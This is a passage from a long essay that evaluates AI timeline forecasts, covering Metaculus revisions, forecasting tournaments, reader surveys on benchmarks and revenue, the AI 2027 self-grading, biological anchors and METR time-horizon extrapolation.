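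In this example she has a three in four chance of revising downwards, but an upward revision would be three times as large. Counting how many revisions go each way is therefore a poor test, because a sound forecaster can make many small changes in one direction and still be right on average. Median dates are particularly misleading. A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, moves her median one year later for every year without it, like the person waiting for a 1 on a twenty-sided die.

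Alexander compared the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for 32 AI milestones, and found that the median milestone had slipped by three years in those six. He treats this as halfway between Platt's law and ideal forecasting, in which dates change only with new information. But a milestone's failure to arrive is itself new information, so even a good forecaster's dates would slip somewhat. The slippage is harder to excuse for milestones that AI had already reached, such as the poker one, whose date slipped by eight years.

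Forecast dates tend to drift later as time passes, so the move earlier on Metaculus is more informative, because it took news strong enough to outweigh that drift. Whether the move also suggests a mistake depends on how much probability the forecasters had originally given to early dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance. If her forecasts are sound, the event will happen in half of the cases where she later reaches 50%. She can therefore reach 50% in at most 20% of cases, because otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. In general, a sound forecaster who starts at *p* has at most a *p*/*c* chance of ever reaching *c*.

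Suppose a Metaculus forecaster gave AGI by 2030 a 15% chance in 2021 and a 50% chance in 2026. Sound forecasts that start at 15% will reach 50% at most 30% of the time, so the rise is only weak evidence against her original forecast. If she had started at 2%, the limit would be 4%, and it would be reasonable to suspect that her original forecast covered too narrow a range of dates. Both forecasts could have had the same median in 2021, so the median alone can't show whether the original forecast was too narrow.

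Forecasts that swing back and forth fail in another way. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that when a sound forecaster changes her probability over time, the squares of those changes should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting probability. For someone who begins at 20%, the limit is 0.16. If she goes to 60%, back to 30% and then up to 75%, her total is 0.45, almost three times the limit. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is overreacting to news. The forecast date on the easier Metaculus question has swung in a similar way, moving earlier by 22 years, later by 15 and then earlier again.

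Forecasters can also react too slowly. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking whether successive revisions of the same forecast go in the same direction. In the economic and energy forecasts he examined, they often did, and he concluded that people take too long to absorb surprises. A crowd's forecast can show the same pattern even if each member reacts immediately to what they know, because news reaches people at different times. Forecasters who leave a prediction unchanged for two years, as Kokotajlo did, add to the delay.

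One large surprise could explain much of the recent shift toward earlier dates, without any persistent error. Neural networks improved with scale faster than most people expected, and surveys, forecasting sites and models all moved earlier in response to the same results. Their shifts therefore aren't separate pieces of evidence that forecasters habitually predict dates that are too late.

But the forecasts didn't change at the same time, as they should have if everyone had responded properly to a single surprise. Metaculus users changed theirs sharply in April 2022 because of the PaLM paper. AI researchers surveyed that summer, when the paper was already public, gave almost the same date as in 2016, and their forecasts changed only in the next survey. Either Metaculus users overreacted or the researchers were slow to update, unless the researchers had good reasons to think the paper unimportant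 and abandoned them within 14 months.

Later progress suggests that forecasters more often expected AI to advance too slowly than too quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress.

Forecasters didn't all revise in the same direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to repeat an earlier forecast of AI's impact by 2040, the average rose slightly. Of those asked, 15% had raised their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11% had lowered theirs by more than one point.

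### Why no single correction works

Readers can't correct AI forecasts for a consistent bias, because people in different periods seem to have erred in different directions. Simon expected to wait 20 years for human-level AI, and the wait has been at least 61. A reader in 2021 might have learned from this to multiply such waits by three, which would have moved that year's Metaculus median from 2049 to 2105. But by 2026, Metaculus users had moved the median earlier, to 2030.

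Correcting forecasts for their recent shift toward earlier dates works no better. The Metaculus median for the arrival of AGI moved 19 years earlier between 2021 and 2026, and another move of that size would put it in 2011.

Simon's forecast was wrong, because 1985 passed without human-level AI. Forecasters have since moved from the 2049 median to 2030, but that doesn't show the earlier median was wrong. If AGI turns out to need something that today's systems lack, it could still arrive around 2049, and the move to 2030 would have been the mistake.

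## How well do forecasters predict AI progress a few years ahead?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but we can now check many forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion made one to three years ahead. Some groups predicted benchmark scores closely a year ahead. Forecasters did worse over three years and on revenue, and most of their large errors were underestimates of AI progress.

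### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

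The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
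| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

It isn't very surprising when one outcome with a 10% probability happens. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' estimates and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

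The experts did better on AI, but perhaps only because they expected more progress from technology in general. They also expected more progress on climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

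Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but the institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

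Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, described by Sarma and colleagues, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated the scores by the widest margins. In the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were again too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best, which suggests that following the field closely helped more than general forecasting skill.

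Forecasts of Olympiad gold became much more accurate as the date approached. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025, and the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2025 to September 2026. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Metaculus question had only 21 forecasters, and it isn't an exact match for the tournament's question because it required a publicly available language model. But superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance in 2022, and a few months ahead it was close to the median forecast on Metaculus.

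### One year ahead

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking its readers to make forecasts about AI in 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most participants came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were fairly good:

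| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

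(On RE-Bench, 0 is the starting program and 1 is a strong human solution, so an AI can score above 1.)

The forecasters were much closer than someone who assumed no change would have been. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to about 72% and on FrontierMath to 24%. A forecast that repeated o3's score on SWE-bench Verified would have been 9 points too low, only slightly worse than the median forecast, which was 7 points too high.

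The almost perfect forecast on FrontierMath also involved some luck. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors largely cancelled out. Looking at the groups separately gives a better idea of how far ahead FrontierMath was predictable, since one week's news moved the forecast so far.

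Participants could also give 80% intervals. They gave 684 usable intervals on the five benchmarks, and about 81% of these contained the result. That is very good calibration on average, though the share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Because hundreds of people were forecasting the same five results, their intervals also provide much less evidence than intervals for hundreds of separate results would.

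Some of the forecasters who underestimated AI scores on Cybench, a hacking test, thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny that might follow. Others cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had instead overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress on software tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that it predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

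A larger panel did much worse when forecasting a similar time ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists and others forecast AI's abilities and effects. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

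A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. When the panel answered, no model had solved more than one of them, although the four best models together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the jump from 7% to 33% represents only four more correct answers. The forecast was still badly wrong, but a test this small can't measure the size of the error very precisely.

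In October 2026 Todd compared more of the panel's forecasts with what had happened. He was scoring himself too, since he had joined the panel in August 2025. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, and by his figures the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. (The institute's 33% came from one quarter's problems, and the problems change.)

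Most panellists also expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that rate in April. Todd had predicted that it would do so on six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and in October his forecast looked on track.

A weakness of Todd's comparison is that he chose which forecasts to discuss and concluded that his own were better than most. But he reports his failures too. Of his five formal forecasts, three have so far fallen within his intervals and two were much too low. The panel's organisers had also reported the LiveCodeBench error months before he did.

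FrontierMath also changed between the forecasts and the final score. A June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), so the 94% score is not strictly comparable with a forecast made for the old version. Corrected answers might explain part of the rise, but AI had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 before the update.

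Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, even though a doubling at the bottom of a benchmark more often leads to another doubling. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so extending a straight line from a low score usually gives a forecast that is too low.

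The AI Digest's readers probably did better than the panel partly because they already expected rapid progress, and progress in 2025 was rapid. If it had stalled, the readers might have looked badly calibrated instead.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The AI Digest's readers made their largest error in forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the readers' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

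Participants saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Cotra, one of the best forecasters overall, also guessed too low, at about $17 billion.

Later revenue forecasts were mostly too low as well. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which assumed that AI would transform the economy within a few years, forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at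 the end of the year may prove too high.

Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The AI Digest's readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Lifland and colleagues graded *AI 2027* in August 2026 and likewise called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, although they think another survey question might have measured it better.

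The readers also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The readers' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. It also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its system during the year.

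Many readers doubted that AI could invent a new kind of biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's rating would also rise if a model could help someone with basic training create a known threat, and that happened. A forecaster can therefore understand the technology fairly well and still lose points because of a question's exact wording.

Other effects were closer to expectations. Most of the panel thought workers would use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd says that he and most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that none has appeared.

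Some effects are difficult to forecast because people disagree about their present size. Lifland and colleagues, for example, try to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In August 2026 they had two sources. A study by the evaluator METR found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The group had also lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which put *AI 2027* further behind schedule on this measure without any change in AI itself.

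### Forecasters who grade themselves

*AI 2027* described a whole course of events, so its authors grade it by pace. If AI took a year and a half to make the progress they had predicted for one year, the pace would be about 67%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at 65%, based on a range of 58% to 66%. They got that range by grouping the predictions into categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and then combining the categories. Combining the individual predictions instead gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress.

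The later figure of 75% came from their August range of 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The two gradings cover different predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't cleanly measure an acceleration.

One of the numbers also depended on which version of their forecast the forecasters used. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace their model predicted, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained a mistake. They report both numbers.

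Their descriptions of 2025 held up well. They predicted AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice, and coding agents that began to change programmers' work. But they imagined one company leading its rivals by three to nine months, and they think the real lead was two months at most. They also imagined the Chinese government merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and there was no sign of it.

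The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

That rate is hard to interpret because the predictions carry no probabilities. It would show good calibration if the authors were about 50% confident in each prediction, but serious overconfidence if they were 80% confident. The authors also avoid easy predictions. A forecaster who predicts every year that no large merger will collapse could score much higher while telling readers almost nothing.

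By its own analysis, the State of AI Report scored 75% on its predictions up to 2024 about what AI companies would do and 63% on those about research, counting half points. It scored only 38% on investment and on geopolitics, with four predictions in each. In 2024, for example, it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline, but the report records that it more than doubled to $3 billion.

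The forecasters say they were wrong about timing more often than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. People who make easy calls and avoid hard ones would expect this pattern. But the forecasters looked for it in their own misses, and some predictions that failed after one year have since had more time to come true.

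Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to check because she attached probabilities. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

She checked them in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph request, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute video. She couldn't tell whether an AI agent had organized a child's birthday party. AI had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, doing mathematics good enough for a top journal, although people doubted that it could write the paper without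 help. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for a hundred guests.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities for the end of the year may still turn out almost exactly right. With four and a half months left, AI had managed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

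| Forecasts | Time ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, four AI outcomes | Up to 3 years | Experts had given the outcomes 25% on average, superforecasters 10% |
| AI Digest survey, five benchmarks | 1 year | 81% of the 80% intervals were right |
| AI Digest survey, revenue | 1 year | 58% of the 80% intervals were right |
| Expert panel, hard programming problems | 1 year | AI passed twice the median forecast within weeks |
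| *AI 2027*, measurable predictions | Under 18 months | Progress at about 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace |
| State of AI Report | 1 year | 48% hits |

The AI Digest's one-year benchmark forecasts look much more accurate than the tournament's three-year forecasts, but the shorter horizon may not be the reason. The AI Digest's readers followed AI closely, while many of the tournament's participants specialized in other subjects or in forecasting itself. One-year forecasts can also fail badly, as the expert panel's did on programming problems.

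In a fair test, the same people would answer the same question at several times before the event. The Olympiad forecasts come closest to this, and they improved as the event approached, although different people made them. In Fye and colleagues' study of older technology forecasts, shorter-range forecasts were also more accurate.

When a quantity grows exponentially, a mistake about its growth rate compounds every year. Suppose revenue grows 4.75-fold a year, as it roughly did in 2025, and a forecaster assumes 2.5-fold. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year, 3.6 after two and 6.9 after three.

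Benchmark scores behave differently because they can't go above 100%. Todd forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. AI had already reached 94% by September 2026, so his forecast will probably look accurate, off by only a few points. But AI came within three points of it more than three years early, and the error in years is what matters for predicting when an advance will arrive.

Even a short-range forecast can quickly go out of date, as Cotra's did in early 2026. Her median forecast was that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time would take a human 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already looked far too low. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The 12-hour estimate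 had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks.

None of these records covers more than about three years. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead. The test on AGI itself will be a single outcome, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

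### From benchmark scores to AGI

The AI Digest's readers were right about benchmarks, but their survey contains good evidence against trusting their AGI timelines for that reason. The AI Futures Project points out that their median date for HLMI was 2030, and that "naively" their accuracy would suggest the world is about on track for it. But readers who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

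If two groups predict benchmark scores equally well but disagree about AGI because they interpret the scores differently, we can't tell from the scores which group is right. For example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, could agree on next year's benchmark results while Erdil expected AGI to take decades, because he considers benchmarks a poorer measure of progress towards it than Lifland does.

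Forecasts from Lifland's own group show how wide the gap between scores and dates can be. In August 2026, Lifland and two colleagues each forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They used the same model and had worked on the same grading of *AI 2027*. All three gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027.

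| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a little over three years wide, and Lifland's is more than 43 years wide. Lifland set his dates later than the model's partly because the model might contain mistakes or omit limits that nobody has thought of. Correct benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026 do little to rule out either problem. An automated coder is also less capable than AGI, so a date for AGI needs further assumptions.

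Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to state clearly and quick to grade. Epoch AI says that RE-Bench's problems give fast feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, whereas a real AI project may involve millions of lines of code. Cotra warns that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. When she checked her forecasts in August, AI was well ahead of them in mathematics but still far from being able to plan a wedding. If AGI's arrival depends on the necessary skill that takes longest to develop, an accurate forecast of the fastest one won't show when AGI will arrive.

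People who agree on what AI can do may still disagree about what will follow. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about what would happen if AI began to speed up AI research. METR reports significant disagreement over how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do this. Some people expect this ability to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

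Readers also can't simply trust whoever has the best short-term record. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

People can forecast at least some AI advances without knowing the ideas that will bring them about. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest's readers didn't know which models would set the benchmark records a year later or what changes in training would produce them. Their forecasts were still closer than a forecast of no change, and most of their intervals were about as reliable as the readers claimed. This is evidence against the strong claim that forecasts carry no information until the route to an advance is visible.

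Defenders of the strong version can fairly object to using these results as evidence about true breakthroughs. They can argue that the route to higher scores was already visible, since companies only had to keep doing what they were doing with more computing power and more training. Some readers who forecast high scores on OSWorld did think of its tasks as ordinary engineering problems that more work would solve.

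But the objection makes "visible" mean much less than being able to name the remaining steps and estimate the work in each. If "more of the same" is enough, people who think today's methods will lead to AGI can say its route is visible too, and the claim no longer rules out their forecasts. If it isn't enough, the AI Digest's readers forecast successfully without a visible route. Olympiad gold is a harder case for both sides, because in 2022 it needed much larger advances than a year's improvement on OSWorld, and even the experts gave it less than a one in ten chance by 2025.

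## Can trends date an advance before its method is known?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends accept that nobody knows how AGI will work, but argue that they can date it anyway. If an ability depends on something measurable, such as computing power, and that quantity grows at a steady rate, they can estimate when the ability will arrive by dividing the remaining distance by the rate. This works if the rate lasts and they know how far away the target is. Both conditions held in computer chess, but AI forecasters have had trouble with both.

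### Computer chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in games between them. Programs that play rated games are rated on the same scale as people, so in 1990 anyone could see roughly how far the best program was behind Garry Kasparov.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the world chess champion around 1998. He later explained that programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved. At that rate, a program 350 points behind would catch up in under eight years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

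People with more expertise in chess made worse predictions. Kasparov said in 1988 that there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and one did that November. In 1990 the engineers who later built Deep Blue wrote in *Scientific American* that their next machine might defeat the champion as early as 1992.

One accurate date doesn't prove much, since Kurzweil has made many predictions. The steady rise in ratings is better evidence. In its study of sudden jumps, AI Impacts looked at the best program's rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump larger than about four years of normal progress.

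By 1990 the route to beating Kasparov was fairly visible, because chess programmers knew that programs played better when they looked further ahead, and faster chips would let them do that. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had tested versions of Belle, a program he co-wrote, against each other, with each version looking a different number of moves ahead. Each extra half-move initially added roughly 200 rating points.

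Go is a better test because programmers didn't yet have the method that would win. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the strongest, guessed that beating the top players without a handicap would take perhaps ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, using neural networks in a way that earlier Go programs hadn't. Coulom's guess was reasonable given how fast programs had been improving, but the new method made them improve faster.

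### How quickly trend forecasts go wrong

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured the errors of trend forecasts. They collected historical costs for 53 technologies. For each past year, they extended the trend from the few years before it and compared the forecast with later costs.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost falls by the same average percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up. In the simplest version, a forecaster who estimates the trend from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead has a typical error proportional to

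√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it dominates at long range because a small mistake in the slope produces a larger error each year. With five years of data, the typical error is 1.1 units one year ahead, 5.5 units ten years ahead and 10 units twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that a refined version of this formula, which allows for shocks that persist, described the real errors well across very different technologies.

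The formula can also give a rough error for dates. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. If a forecaster has five years of data and expects the cost to reach a target in ten years, she will typically be wrong by five or six years. With twenty years of data, she will typically be wrong by about four years.

This is good evidence that trends contain information about timing, but it doesn't transfer easily to AGI. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs hadn't clearly been falling, and all the products they studied already existed. Someone forecasting when solar power will be cheaper than coal can also look up the price of coal, whereas AGI has no such figure to compare a trend against.

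### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to supply the missing figure by comparing AI with the brain. Her model, known as biological anchors, dates transformative AI in five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
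3. Estimate how quickly computing gets cheaper.
4. Estimate how much a company would be willing to spend on training one system.
5. Find the year in which that spending buys enough computing.

For the first step, Cotra used several biological quantities as anchors. The smallest was the computing a human brain does while growing up. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. The largest was all the computing done by every nervous system in the history of evolution. Between them were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which depended on how long the network had to work on a task before it learned whether it had succeeded.

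Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the requirement, and from that a distribution for the date. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for brains is almost useless for estimating what computers need. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods, which would make the amount of computation required by 2020's methods irrelevant.

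Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was more useful for setting bounds than for naming a year. If known methods would be enough by the middle of the century, a better method could only bring the date forward. Karnofsky's reply addresses Yudkowsky's point about new methods but not his point about brains. The bound holds only if known methods would work with the amount of computing the anchors suggest, and Yudkowsky used the example of the brain's 20 watts to argue that nobody had grounds for thinking so.

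### Which of Cotra's inputs were right?

Alexander checked the model six years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used data from Epoch AI to check Cotra's assumptions and those of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres, but she hadn't allowed for companies training their models for longer. Her big mistake was on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

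AI researchers combine these inputs into "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. With constant growth, that takes:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to grow a trillionfold |
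|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Only the algorithm estimate corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Nearly all of the ten-year difference comes from one input. Crox got a similar result when he put the new numbers into Davidson's full model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. With the 68% figure, the trillionfold increase would take 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for about four years of the error. The rest arose because the study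 had measured an easy task. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms can appear to improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The strange anchors mattered much less. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a version with only the most plausible anchor gives almost the same dates. This doesn't show that the anchors were right, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody knows how much computing it needs. Alexander can only say that the estimates match how far AI seems to have left to go. He compares Cotra's date of about 2050 with what people expect now because there is no outcome to compare it with yet, so only her inputs have failed so far.

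Yudkowsky's prediction of a new method has also had mixed results. Alexander thinks no shift has been large enough to make the model irrelevant. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 even if the existing approach was slow, because researchers would then look for something better. Forecasters have since accepted his earlier dates, mostly because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra expected.

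A wider distribution would have improved Cotra's forecast. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the date forecasters now give as their median. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as calling the model overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had allowed for algorithmic progress of anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, early dates would have received much more of the probability.

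### Time horizons

Five years after Cotra's model, METR researchers began to measure what AI systems can do rather than the computing behind them. Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent would complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any agent had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

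METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which are shorter than the 50% horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone.

If the horizon is now *h*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *H*, the wait in months is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

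If *h* is 3 hours, roughly the horizon of the best public models in autumn 2025, a working month of about 167 hours is 5.8 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away. The last column below uses newer figures, a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These come from The Information's account of METR's November update, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

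| Target | From 3 hours, doubling every 7 months | From 3 hours, doubling every 4 months | From 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 41 months | 23 months | 7 months |
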